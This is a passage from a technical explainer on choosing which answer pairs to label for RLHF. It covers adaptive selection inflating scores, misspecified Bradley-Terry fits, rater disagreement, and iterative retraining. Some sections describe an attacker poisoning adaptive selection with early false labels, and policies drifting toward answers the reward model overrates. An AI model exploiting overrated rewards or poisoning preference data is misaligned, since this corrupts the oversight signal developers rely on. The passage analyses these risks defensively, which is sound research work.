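| A second label only if the first is a win | 0.375 |

One win in two labels gives an estimate of 0.5 under all three rules. But the second rule stops collecting labels when the estimate is high, while the third stops when an answer's estimate is low by chance, so later labels can't correct it. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the rule. Close-contest pairing makes verdicts that push scores apart more likely than random pairing does.

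Another limitation of the Bayesian result is that a posterior is right on average only over rewards drawn from its prior. If the prior treats very large reward gaps as plausible, a few labels that favor the same response by chance can still produce very large estimates.

Adaptive selection may also make standard confidence intervals invalid. If the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, the error in an estimated reward gap is approximately a weighted sum of independent labelling errors, with weights that depend only on the design. Under adaptive selection, the weights also depend on earlier labelling errors. Zhao and Jun's algorithm avoids this problem by collecting fresh labels on the selected pairs at the end.

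### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Statisticians often pull estimates based on few comparisons towards the middle, because an essay that has won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. Hamilton and Tawn tested four such corrections, and the choice of correction mattered far more when pairs were selected adaptively than when they were selected at random. The table gives the standard deviation of the essay scores in Bramley and Vitello's data.

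| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All verdicts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's general method for reducing bias | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjust each essay's number of wins (ε = 0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Add results against an average dummy essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Add results between every pair of essays (α = 0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Add results between every pair of essays (α = 0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

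The third row is the default correction on No More Marking, a popular platform for comparative judgement. This correction adds ε(1 − 2 × win rate) to an essay's number of wins. Under adaptive pairing, most essays win about half of their comparisons because they meet opponents with similar scores. The correction is therefore almost zero, even for an essay whose score is far too high.

The methods in the last two rows add a small fraction of a win and a loss for each essay against every other essay. These imaginary results link essays that adaptive pairing does not pair, which brings the two ends of the scale closer together. The method is also Bayesian, since it amounts to a prior on each pair's win probability. No single α suits every case, because the stronger setting gave the most realistic spread for adaptive pairs but shrank the random-pair scores too much.

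Hamilton and Tawn found similar results in simulations with 100 items, 20 comparisons per item and a true standard deviation of 2. Under random pairing, all four corrections worked well. When items were paired with others that had the same number of wins, only the α correction gave about the right spread, and some scores were still too extreme.

Their preferred remedy treats the estimated scores as the truth, simulates the assessment 40 times with the same selection rule, and estimates new scores each time. The average difference between the new scores and the originals estimates the bias, which the method subtracts from the original scores. In the simulations, this brought the bias close to zero whichever correction they started with. The same simulated assessments also supplied confidence intervals.

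The procedure needs computing time and an exact record of the selection rule, but no extra labels. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the real essays because the details of the rule were unavailable.

### Changing how the pairs are chosen

Pollitt, who developed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulated data did not resemble real assessments. In simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch of Digital Assess, adaptive pairing did work best when the true quality of the work varied widely and judges could reliably tell better work from worse. But results from earlier adaptive assessments can't establish that real work varies that widely, because adaptive pairing may have exaggerated the spread of their scores too. The experiment with real essays is a better answer to Pollitt's objection.

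Rangel-Smith and Lynch accepted that the coefficient could be inflated and proposed a less adaptive algorithm. It sets a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the scores in each pair and requires 12 to 15 rounds before anyone relies on the coefficient. Highly rated essays are then compared more often with clearly lower-rated ones, which can reveal when a high score was due to luck. However, each comparison provides less information. A gap of 1.5 provides 60% as much as a comparison between equally rated essays, and a gap of 2.5 provides 28%.

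When Kimbell asked about the proposal, Bramley considered a gap of 1.5 sensible, with at least 15 rounds. But he questioned whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with more rounds. Kimbell replied that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that a moderate amount can keep much of the saving. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing when judges could distinguish the work well. No More Marking, however, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

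De Vrindt and colleagues tried to improve the early rounds, when the scores are least reliable. Their rule first pairs essays with similar text, then gradually gives more weight to Fisher information. In their simulations, it needed fewer judgments and reduced the inflation. But it would work poorly for a narrow policy, because it would start by pairing near-duplicates.

Verhavert and colleagues instead adapted a method from computerised tests, where the difficulty of each question is known before a student sees it. Examiners first score a reference set of essays using non-adaptive pairs, and those scores then stay fixed. They then compare each new essay with a randomly chosen reference essay of about average quality. After each comparison, the software updates only the new essay's score and picks the next reference essay that would provide the most information, usually the one with the closest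 score.

Fixed opponents prevent a group of lucky essays from inflating one another's scores. In the earlier example, an average essay with an estimate of 1.39 would now meet essays that are that good, and would win only about two of its next ten comparisons on average. Its estimate would then fall to about 0.49. Verhavert and colleagues report that the method needed fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing, without reducing accuracy or increasing the spread of scores. However, errors in the reference scores carry over to the score of every new essay.

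The reference set also has to be large enough and well measured. A set of 140 essays with 37 comparisons per essay would require 2,590 comparisons. This could be worthwhile for a developer who repeatedly tests new models against the same set of older ones. It is less practical for training, because rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so each prompt would need its own reference set. A set of 16 answers with 14 comparisons each requires 112 labels, so 10,000 labels would build reference sets for only 89 prompts, before any new answers were judged.

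### Could reward models have the same problem?

A reward model shares its weights across all answers, so one lucky verdict has less influence over any one answer's score. But labels can still be scarce relative to the number of weights. The adaptive essay study had about seven verdicts for each unknown score, while a developer who trains a final layer with 4,096 weights on 10,000 labels has only about 2.4 labels per weight. Regularisation, which keeps the weights small, then has a large effect on the result.

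Entropy sampling seems the most likely rule to reproduce the stretching, because it favors near-ties, which provide little information about the scale of the rewards. If the first batch of labels happens to be unusually consistent, the estimated rewards will be too large, and later near-ties will do little to correct them. Disagreement and D-optimal rules should be safer, because they can return to a pair with a large estimated gap if that gap is still uncertain.

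Rules that look for the largest gap may have the opposite bias, underestimating gaps on average. An overestimated gap gets more labels, which correct it, while an underestimated gap gets none. Collecting a second label only after a win follows the same pattern.

Stretching the reward scale would change the policy even if every preference stayed in the right order. Multiplying all the rewards by 3 changes the optimal policy in the same way as dividing β by 3. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and 55% of people prefer the first. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. If the reward model triples the reward gap between the answers, that rises to 99.8%, so the next round of pairs will contain even more duplicates.

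The language-model experiments described earlier mostly compared selection rules by their accuracy on held-out preferences or by the trained policy's win rate. Tripling every reward gap leaves accuracy unchanged, so we can't tell from those accuracy results whether adaptive selection stretched the rewards. The size of the effect in practice is still unknown.

No More Marking's guidance page *Reliability* recommends also reporting the correlation between the scores from two independent groups of judges. A developer could similarly split the budget between two runs, each with its own labelers and its own adaptively chosen pairs. A low correlation between the two reward models' scores would indicate unreliable rankings, but a high one would not rule out stretching, because two equally stretched scales can still correlate perfectly.

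To detect stretching, the developer needs labels on pairs that the selection rule did not choose. The developer can set aside some random pairs, have people label them, and find the number s for which

P(A beats B) = σ(s × predicted reward gap)

fits those labels best. If the reward model is well calibrated, s will be close to 1. If the model has tripled the gaps, s will be about one third. With 500 random pairs whose predicted gaps are around 1.5, the developer can estimate s to within about 0.15, at a cost of 5% of a 10,000-label budget. Multiplying the rewards by s then corrects a uniform stretch.

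This check fails if the random pairs all come from a policy whose outputs have already converged. With predicted gaps of only 0.1, the margin of error for s would be about 1.8, too wide to distinguish a good scale from a badly stretched one. The test pairs should therefore come from a more varied pool, such as answers from both the current policy and earlier checkpoints.

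## What is lost when the preference model is wrong or some answers are never compared?

Rescaling can correct uniformly stretched rewards only if some set of rewards fits people's judgments. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but prefer A to C only 45% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each 60% win rate means a reward gap of 0.41, so the gap between A and C should be 0.81 and A should win 69% of the time. A developer who collects comparisons only between A and B and between B and C will predict 69%, and more labels on those pairs won't reveal the error.

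### The design can decide which answer wins

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition for a set of rewards to exist. The log-odds of the win rates, log(p/(1 − p)), must add up to zero around every loop of answers. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.41 + 0.41 + 0.20, or 1.01, so no set of rewards fits those win rates.

The developer can still fit Bradley-Terry rewards to these preferences, but the fitted rewards depend on which pairs people compared. The last column shows the optimal policy for those rewards at β = 0.1, assuming the reference policy gives all three answers equally often.

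| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Prediction for the pair left out | True rate | Policy's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 69% of the time | 45% | A (98%) |
| A–B and A–C | C, A, B | B beats C 35% of the time | 60% | C (88%) |
| A–C and B–C | B, C, A | A beats B 35% of the time | 60% | B (98%) |
| All three equally | A, B, C | – | – | A (56%) |

Even with unlimited labels, each answer ranks first under one of the two-pair designs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted verdict probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If the model is right, the divergence can be zero for every pair at once, so the weights stop mattering once there are enough labels. If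 the model is wrong, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the design determines which pairs take priority.

Sampling pairs at random from the policy is also a way of choosing what to compare. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for the case where every answer has its own reward and labels are unlimited. The fitted rewards then rank answers by their average chance of beating a random draw from the pool, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C's average win rate is 53%, A's is 50.5% and B's is 43%, so C gets the highest reward because it does well against A. If the policy then moved mostly to C, the next fit would give B the highest reward, and the one after that would give it to A. A developer who retrained on only the latest labels could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

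For the same reason, near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated answers. If the pool contains ten paraphrases of A, answers that beat A get ten times as much credit for it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so that paraphrases share the weight of a single answer. The weights depend on a measure of distance between texts, so a poor measure would make them unreliable.

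A linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, as Ge and colleagues proved and Halpern and colleagues also report. This can happen because the model uses the same feature weights for all pairs, so it may fit the many comparisons that point in other directions at the expense of the unanimous one. The choice of pairs affects the outcome here too, because it determines which directions have the most comparisons.

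Another option, Nash learning from human feedback, uses win rates directly instead of a single score for each answer. It trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For the three answers above, without a KL penalty, the resulting policy gives A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. No other policy would beat it more than half the time. But the developer needs all three win rates to find this policy, so someone must also compare A with C.

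### How a single score can fail

Inattention can produce the same kind of inconsistency. Xing's model multiplies the reward gap by a factor for how much of the difference the rater notices, which varies from pair to pair. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, but C's flaw is harder to spot next to A than next to B. People might then choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but if each pair gets the same number of labels, B gets the highest reward because it wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 53.5%.

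A pair can look like a near-tie because the answers are equally good or because the rater missed something, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. If raters notice only a quarter of the difference in quality, establishing which answer is better takes about 16 times as many labels. Xing points out that choosing pairs more cleverly can't replace attention, so more time per pair or help with checking facts may be a better use of money than extra labels.

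These failures seem to occur in practice. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more cyclic preference than sampling noise would explain. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, tested the assumption of a single score per team on nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected it at the 5% level in all nine.

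### Designs that leave nothing to test

Singh and Davidov prove that their tests can't detect a bad fit when the compared pairs form a tree, as they do in a path design. Their proof covers numerical results such as points margins, but the same is true of win rates. A tree that links 16 answers has 15 pairs and 15 independent reward gaps to estimate, so the gaps can match any 15 win rates exactly.

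Each additional pair closes a loop and provides one check. In the example of A, B and C, about 95 labels on each of the three pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the inconsistency. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that when people compare every pair among n items k times, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Cycles that involve only a few of many items are harder to find, and Singh and Davidov prove that an overall test can miss them even when it uses every pair.

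A developer who buys one label per prompt gets no loops of comparisons within a prompt, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, that could test the preference model. The developer can only check whether the reward model predicts people's judgments on pairs that the selection rule would not have picked. A high reliability coefficient can't replace this check, because adaptive pairing can inflate it.

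### When raters want different things

The win rates in the first example can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose 9 of 20 raters rank the answers A, B, C; 3 rank them B, C, A; 3 rank them C, A, B; and 5 rank them C, B, A. Then 12 of the 20 prefer A to B, 12 prefer B to C, and only 9 prefer A to C.

A rule that selects pairs with uncertain verdicts can spend a large part of the labeling budget on prompts where people simply disagree. Entropy sampling keeps choosing an evenly split pair indefinitely, and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also returns to such pairs because their estimated reward gap never becomes clearly different from zero. Sampling by ensemble disagreement should handle these pairs better, because after 100 labels on one of them the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.2 and the ensemble members' estimates differ little.

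The choice of rater matters too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common model in which rater j prefers A with probability σ(a_j × gap), where a_j is the rater's reliability. On a near-tie, the information in a label is proportional to a_j², so a label from a rater who is twice as reliable provides four times as much information. The survey also describes methods that use this to choose the pair and the rater together.

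A rater with unusual values can look careless. Suppose 70% of raters like concise answers, 30% like detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. If the developer chooses raters at random, the concise answer wins 66% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.66. The minority's labels often contradict the fitted rewards, so the model gives those raters a low reliability. If the selection rule then excludes them, the concise answer wins 90% of the time and the gap rises to 2.2. Assigning raters to pairs at random avoids this, though it also collects some labels from people who really are careless.

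Collecting several labels from each rater also helps. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater. Two labels from one person take about as much time as one label from each of two people, and the developer only has to record who gave each label.

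### Careless and deliberately false labels

Random mistakes affect some designs more than others. Suppose 5% of labels are accidentally reversed and the developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

| True reward gap | Win rate with 5% of labels reversed | Fitted gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 2.4 | 87.5% | 1.95 | 19% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 44% |

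When two answers are nearly tied, raters' mistakes shrink every fitted score gap by about the same proportion, which rescaling can undo. When one answer is much better, mistakes account for most of the worse answer's wins, so the fitted gap depends mostly on the error rate. A developer who trains a reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps should therefore include an error rate in the model.

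Deliberately false labels are more dangerous than random errors because they can all bias the results in the same direction. Makur and Singh cite work in which a small fraction of malicious voters defeated standard spectral methods, which compute scores from a matrix of comparison results. That work also proposes a more robust ranking algorithm. The survey describes versions of DPO that train against worst-case changes to the preferences. These methods protect the fitting step but not the choice of pairs, and there is much less evidence on how to make that choice robust. In simulations by Heckel and colleagues, two selection algorithms often failed when random numbers replaced some of the win probabilities, but those changes were not designed to mislead.

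An attacker can exploit adaptive selection by submitting a few false labels early on. If these labels make the wrong answer look clearly better, the selection rule retires the pair, and no honest rater sees it again. Limiting how many labels any one person gives on similar pairs and checking a few retired pairs both reduce this risk.

A D-optimal design gives some protection against isolated false labels. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a label's leverage, which measures how strongly it affects its own predicted value, is at most k/n for k weights and n labels. With 100 weights and 10,000 labels, the limit is 1%. Under random sampling, a label on a rare kind of answer can have a leverage close to 100% when the data contains no similar comparisons to offset it. This limit doesn't protect against raters who coordinate their false labels.

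### Answers that nobody compared

A reward model can predict human judgments of current answers very accurately and still be badly wrong about other answers. The survey writes the true value of an answer as its predicted reward plus an error. Training doesn't sample these errors evenly, because it moves the policy towards answers with high predicted rewards, including those whose rewards are high only by mistake.

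Suppose the reference policy gives a misleading answer once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the usual answer although people consider it worse. Training at β = 0.1 would raise its probability to 69%, as with the rare excellent answer in an earlier example. Yet a test set of 500 random pairs from the reference policy has less than a 10% chance of containing that answer. The narrower the policy that supplies the pairs, the more answers are too rare to be likely to appear in the test set.

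The survey describes two defences: subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward before training the policy on it, and averaging several reward models. Both depend on the reward models scoring unfamiliar answers differently. If they were all trained on the same narrow set of pairs, they may all make the same mistake.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers should correct such mistakes, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can also create a harmful loop. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the next set of training data. Even if the new labels correct the mistake, the policy may already have moved to other answers that the reward model scores unreliably. They call this failure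 alignment collapse.

Their analysis treats the retrained reward model as a function of the policy. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ(θ) the reward model's parameters after training on that policy's answers. A change in θ affects the training objective in two ways, directly through the answers and indirectly through φ(θ). Standard training follows only the direct effect. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the indirect effect to each answer's score:

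−γ × (predicted win probability − true win probability) × (∇r(y) · ∇gap)

Here γ sets the strength of the correction. The probabilities are those of answer y being preferred to a reference answer, and the gradients are with respect to the reward model's parameters. When the dot product is positive, the correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. If y and the reference answer are near-duplicates, their gradients nearly cancel in ∇gap, so the correction is close to zero.

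The approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term favours any answer whose label would raise the reward model's scores for the policy's answers in general, even if that answer isn't good. The approximation considers only how training on an answer would change its own score, and honest labels should move that score towards its true value.

The true win probability is unknown, so the team tested two versions of the correction. The "relaxed" version gets the probability from whatever supplies the labels. The "lookahead" version estimates the error from how much the reward model's predicted gap changed in its latest update.

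In a simulation with a known true reward, standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while the relaxed correction reached it. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. A simpler change, either enlarging the layers to 256 units or keeping every past sample, also removed most of the problem with standard training. Keeping the latest 500 samples did not reliably help.

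The language-model experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and ran for 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
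|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The 63% result is of limited use to a developer who pays for labels. The relaxed version needs a preference probability for all eight candidates, while standard training needs one only for the chosen answer. The lookahead version needs no extra labels, but its advantage is small and was measured in a single training run.

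The labels were also unusual because they came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which favored answers it gave a high probability. The correction may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to the original model. The comparisons were only among the trained models, so they don't show whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

The simulation's result about past samples is the most practical finding, because keeping old labels takes no extra work. The result also agrees with the earlier example of a policy that cycles when each fit uses only the latest labels.

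### Reusing labels for another model

Labels often outlast the model a developer collected them for, but the limited evidence on reusing them suggests caution. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, the two copies of Gemma-2B did best with different preference datasets. The purpose also matters. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, the DeltaQwen pairs worked best for fine-tuning and worst for reward modelling.

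Pairs selected using Fisher information may be less reusable with a new model, partly because the selection rule avoids pairs that would add little to the current model's estimates. A pair can add little because the model already predicts the answer confidently or because it can't represent the difference between the responses. If a new model has features that separate clarity from warmth and the old one did not, the old rule would not have favored pairs in which the two conflict. Randomly chosen pairs were not fitted to any particular model, so they are likely to be the most reusable part of the dataset.

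### What a random share costs

The main safeguard is to choose some pairs at random. If a share ε of the labels goes to random pairs, the average information per label becomes

M = (1 − ε) M_selected + ε M_random

The second term can't reduce the information in any direction, so the design keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information the selected pairs alone would provide. The variance of any estimated reward gap therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), and collecting 1/(1 − ε) times as many labels is enough to offset the increase.

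| Random share | Most extra labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

A developer who gives 2,000 of every 10,000 labels to random pairs would need at most 12,500 labels to match the precision of 10,000 labels on selected pairs. The number needed is usually lower because random pairs also provide information. The calculation assumes a fixed design for selecting pairs, so it is only a guide for adaptive rules, which use earlier labels to choose later pairs.

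Like the pairs for checking the reward scale, the random share should come from a broader pool than the current policy's answers. The pool could also include other models' answers, with repeats removed.

Giving a share of the labels to random pairs is better at revealing a wrong preference model than at correcting it. If the earlier design, which compares only A with B and B with C, gives 20% of its labels to random pairs, the fitted model still predicts that A beats C 64% of the time, because only one label in 15 compares A with C. But with 10,000 labels, 667 compare A with C, which is enough to show clearly that the true rate is near 45%.

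Importance weighting can reduce the design's influence on the fit. The developer chooses how often each pair ought to count and multiplies each label's term in the fit by

target share of the pair / share of labels it received

If the three pairs should count equally, each label comparing A with C gets a weight of 5 and each of the other labels gets 0.71. The fitted model then matches the one fitted to equal shares, which predicts that A beats C 53% of the time. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 4,700 equally weighted ones. If a fraction ε of the pairs is drawn at random according to the target shares, no weight exceeds 1/ε, and the full set of labels provides at least as much information as the random ones alone. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues use importance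 weighting when they retrain reward models on a changing policy's answers.

Weighting requires the developer to record the probability with which the rule chose each pair, and no weight can help a pair whose probability was zero. Even the weighted fit is wrong about A and C, since no single set of rewards can be right. Weighting also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative group of raters unless the developer records who was asked and adjusts for it.

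The other safeguard is to keep some random pairs out of training as a test set. The 500 pairs suggested earlier for checking the reward scale can also serve as this set, and they estimate the reward model's average accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. But if a tenth of the labels come from a minority with different preferences, the estimate for that group is uncertain by about 14 points. The test set also misses rare answers and becomes out of date as the policy changes, so each round needs some new pairs.

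A developer can look for overrated answers before training reaches them. For each of a few hundred prompts, the developer generates 64 answers from the broader pool, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and asks people to compare it with the policy's usual answer. If the high-scoring answers win much less often than the reward model predicts, further training on those scores is likely to make the policy worse. These comparisons also make useful training labels, but the developer must keep them apart from the random test set, because the reward model's scores determined which answers people saw.
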